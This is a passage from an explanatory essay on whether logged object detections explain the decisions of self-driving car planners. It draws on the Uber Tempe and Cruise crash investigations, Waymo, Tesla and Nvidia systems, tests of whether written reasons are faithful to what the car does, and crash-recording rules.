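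The main error after the impact was in locating her. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was in view of the LiDAR sensors that the collision software used. The software used the most recent object track, which was inaccurate, and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. This triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software didn't treat the spot as a valid stopping place. Exponent called the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If that is right, correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

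The car made its final stop because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The stop didn't depend on recognizing that a woman was underneath. The car had briefly detected her legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Someone who found that detection in the log could easily have mistaken it for the reason the car stopped.

In both crashes, the software's label for the pedestrian became unstable. In Tempe, each change of label erased the history that the software needed to predict the woman's path. In San Francisco, Exponent concluded that the unstable label did not contribute to the car's response after the collision, because the software responded to a pedestrian and an unidentified small object in the same way. The error in the pedestrian's recorded position did contribute. Investigators need to know how the software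 uses logged data to tell which parts of it explain the car's actions.

Investigators could find this out because both systems were largely modular. Uber's software predicted paths for labelled objects and adjusted the car's plan to avoid them. Cruise used a prediction network that the report calls "end-to-end", but its output went to a separate planning system. The recorded objects were therefore inputs to the cars' decisions, along with rules and other kinds of data.

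Investigators still needed the companies' help. Uber gave the NTSB its data and a playback of the sensor records. Exponent spent several days at Cruise, reviewed perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame in Cruise's own software, and interviewed employees. Many technical details are redacted in the published version of Exponent's report, which Koopman (2024), at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on for a later study of the crash.

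### The same log from a neural planner

Suppose a car with one of the neural planners described earlier had logged the same labels and predicted paths as the Tempe car, and had reacted just as late.

| Planner | What the object log would establish | What else investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut | Which predictions the planner used | Candidate trajectories and cost weights, to recompute the choice |
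| DSDNet | What each detected object added to the cost | The learned cost of each candidate |
| P3 and QuAD | Nothing, because they plan without an object list | The predicted occupancy |
| VAD | Which object positions the planner received | The object and map queries |
| UniAD | What the network had detected | The ego queries and BEV features; the occupancy used in the final step |
| 2019 planner and PARA-Drive | What information was available to the planner | The features that the planner read |

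For the planners in the last row, the log could look as convincing as Uber's, with the car reacting a moment after the label stops changing, even if the label did not cause the reaction. Both might have come from the sensor data becoming clearer as the car got closer, in which case stabilizing the label would not have made the car react sooner.

Engineers who have saved the sensor data and the exact software version can run the deletion tests described earlier on the crash data, or rerun the software with the pedestrian's label held constant. For a neural planner, the saved data and software would be more useful to an investigator than a list of detected objects.

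### What companies say about their current systems

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's system, in which one part of the network turns camera, LiDAR and radar data into readable objects and learned vectors. Another part, based on a vision-language model, helps with rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both parts feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory.

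A slide by Tsui in *ML at Waymo* (2026) likewise groups objects and learned vectors as the output of the first part. So by Waymo's account, the planner receives information about objects but can also use anything in the vectors that the objects leave out. The slide lists driving actions and predictions about other road users as separate outputs of the decoder, so it doesn't establish that the trajectory depends on the predictions.

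The objects have a clearer role in a separate Waymo system that checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this system tests plans against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks dangerous ones. If it rejected a plan because the car would have hit a detected cyclist, a record of the rejection would explain the correction but not the original plan. The checking system is partly AI, so its decisions may need explaining too. Neither post gives figures for how often it intervenes, and outsiders can't inspect it.

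Waymo says the check addresses the opacity of pure end-to-end systems. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, similarly criticized competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), arguing that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern about opacity is reasonable.

Tesla has moved away from detecting objects explicitly. In a keynote, Elluswamy (2023), who leads its AI team, presented networks that predicted occupancy, lanes and the movements of other road users, and said that a network could use all of these to plan. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) describes a single network that turns camera video and other sensor data into driving actions without explicitly detecting vehicles or road boundaries. A Tesla (2026) conference page calls version 14.2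 of its driving software "end-to-end driving models".

Elluswamy's main argument for the change is that engineers can't write down everything a good driver weighs. One of his examples is a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Designers would normally set a high penalty for entering that lane, and it's hard to specify in advance how bad a puddle must be to justify crossing over. He also argues that the handover from perception to planning loses information.

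Tesla's network can still output occupancy, objects and traffic lights, but Elluswamy calls everything except the driving actions "auxiliary". By his account, these are side outputs, like PARA-Drive's, that can help train the network and find faults. He also suggests that they provide some guarantees about safety, but that claim seems too strong for outputs the car doesn't need in order to drive.

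Elluswamy also infers the network's reasoning from what the car does. In one video, a car ahead spins out of control, and the Tesla brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits a barrier and bounces back. He says the network understood that the car would do this. The braking shows that the network reacted early, but it might have learned to brake whenever a car ahead slides sideways. Testing the planner on an edited version of the video with no barrier would help settle this, but only Tesla can run that test.

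*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduces an Nvidia model that writes an explanation and generates a trajectory. Nvidia said in the paper that it planned to release the model, which would let outsiders test it directly instead of relying on videos.

Less evidence is available about Waabi and Wayve, which both describe their driving systems as end-to-end. Waabi also calls its system interpretable, and its researchers' QuAD planner shows how a plan can depend on readable occupancy predictions. But they tested QuAD in simulation, which doesn't establish what runs on Waabi's trucks. Wayve has presented a research model, LINGO-2, that drives while producing a written commentary. Outsiders can read the commentary, but they would need access to the model to find out whether the commentary affects the driving.

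### What the passenger sees

The screen in a car is a separate product, and what it shows may have little to do with what the planner receives. In the Tempe crash, the tablet in front of Uber's operator displayed the route and the car's movement. The software had been tracking an object for more than four seconds when it began to hold back braking, and it did not alert the operator at that point.

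Waymo and Tesla show passengers a drawing of the surrounding traffic. Designers may leave out objects to keep the drawing simple, or smooth their movements to prevent flicker. A cyclist's absence from the drawing therefore doesn't prove that the planner missed her. If Tesla's drawing comes from the outputs that Elluswamy calls auxiliary, it could be accurate even if those outputs don't affect how the car drives.

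### Written reasons

A written reason can identify one cause, which a set of boxes can't. When a display shows a cyclist, a van and a red light, for example, text can make clear that the car is stopping for the light. Text can also describe what is hard to draw, such as a police officer's hand signals. Alpamayo writes its explanation, which Nvidia calls a Chain of Causation, before generating the trajectory, so the text can influence the plan. But the part that generates the trajectory also uses the model's internal representation of the camera images and the car's past motion, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network can also reason in words before acting, but it can skip this step to save time.

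Nvidia reports that reinforcement learning made Alpamayo's reasoning and actions 37% more consistent. Consistency matters because a car that outputs "stopping for the cyclist" and then accelerates is unreliable. But the text and trajectory, like the 2019 planner's boxes and costs, can agree without either affecting the other. Deleting the object mentioned in the text, as one of the earlier counterfactual studies did, tests whether the stated reason is true. Researchers could test whether the text affects the plan by keeping the images the same and changing "stopping for the cyclist" to "the road is clear". If the car still stopped in the same place, the text probably had little effect.

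### What the rules require

Existing rules on recording require much less than an explanation of the car's actions. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Exponent cited Cruise's report under this order for basic facts such as the time, speed limit and software version, but used Cruise's own logs for the car's detections, predictions and plans.

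UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to record when certain events happen, including the driver switching the system on or off, the system asking the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. A log of detections alone would not satisfy the regulation, because it would not include these events. A company could also comply without showing that any detection had affected the car's plan.

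Cruise's dealings with regulators show that a record of a crash also needs an explanation. The day after the crash, its staff met officials and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video from nine cameras. The dragging was visible in one of the nine views. Staff had decided to rely on the video and did not point out the dragging, and in three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, called this approach "fundamentally flawed". Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose that its car had moved again after the impact.
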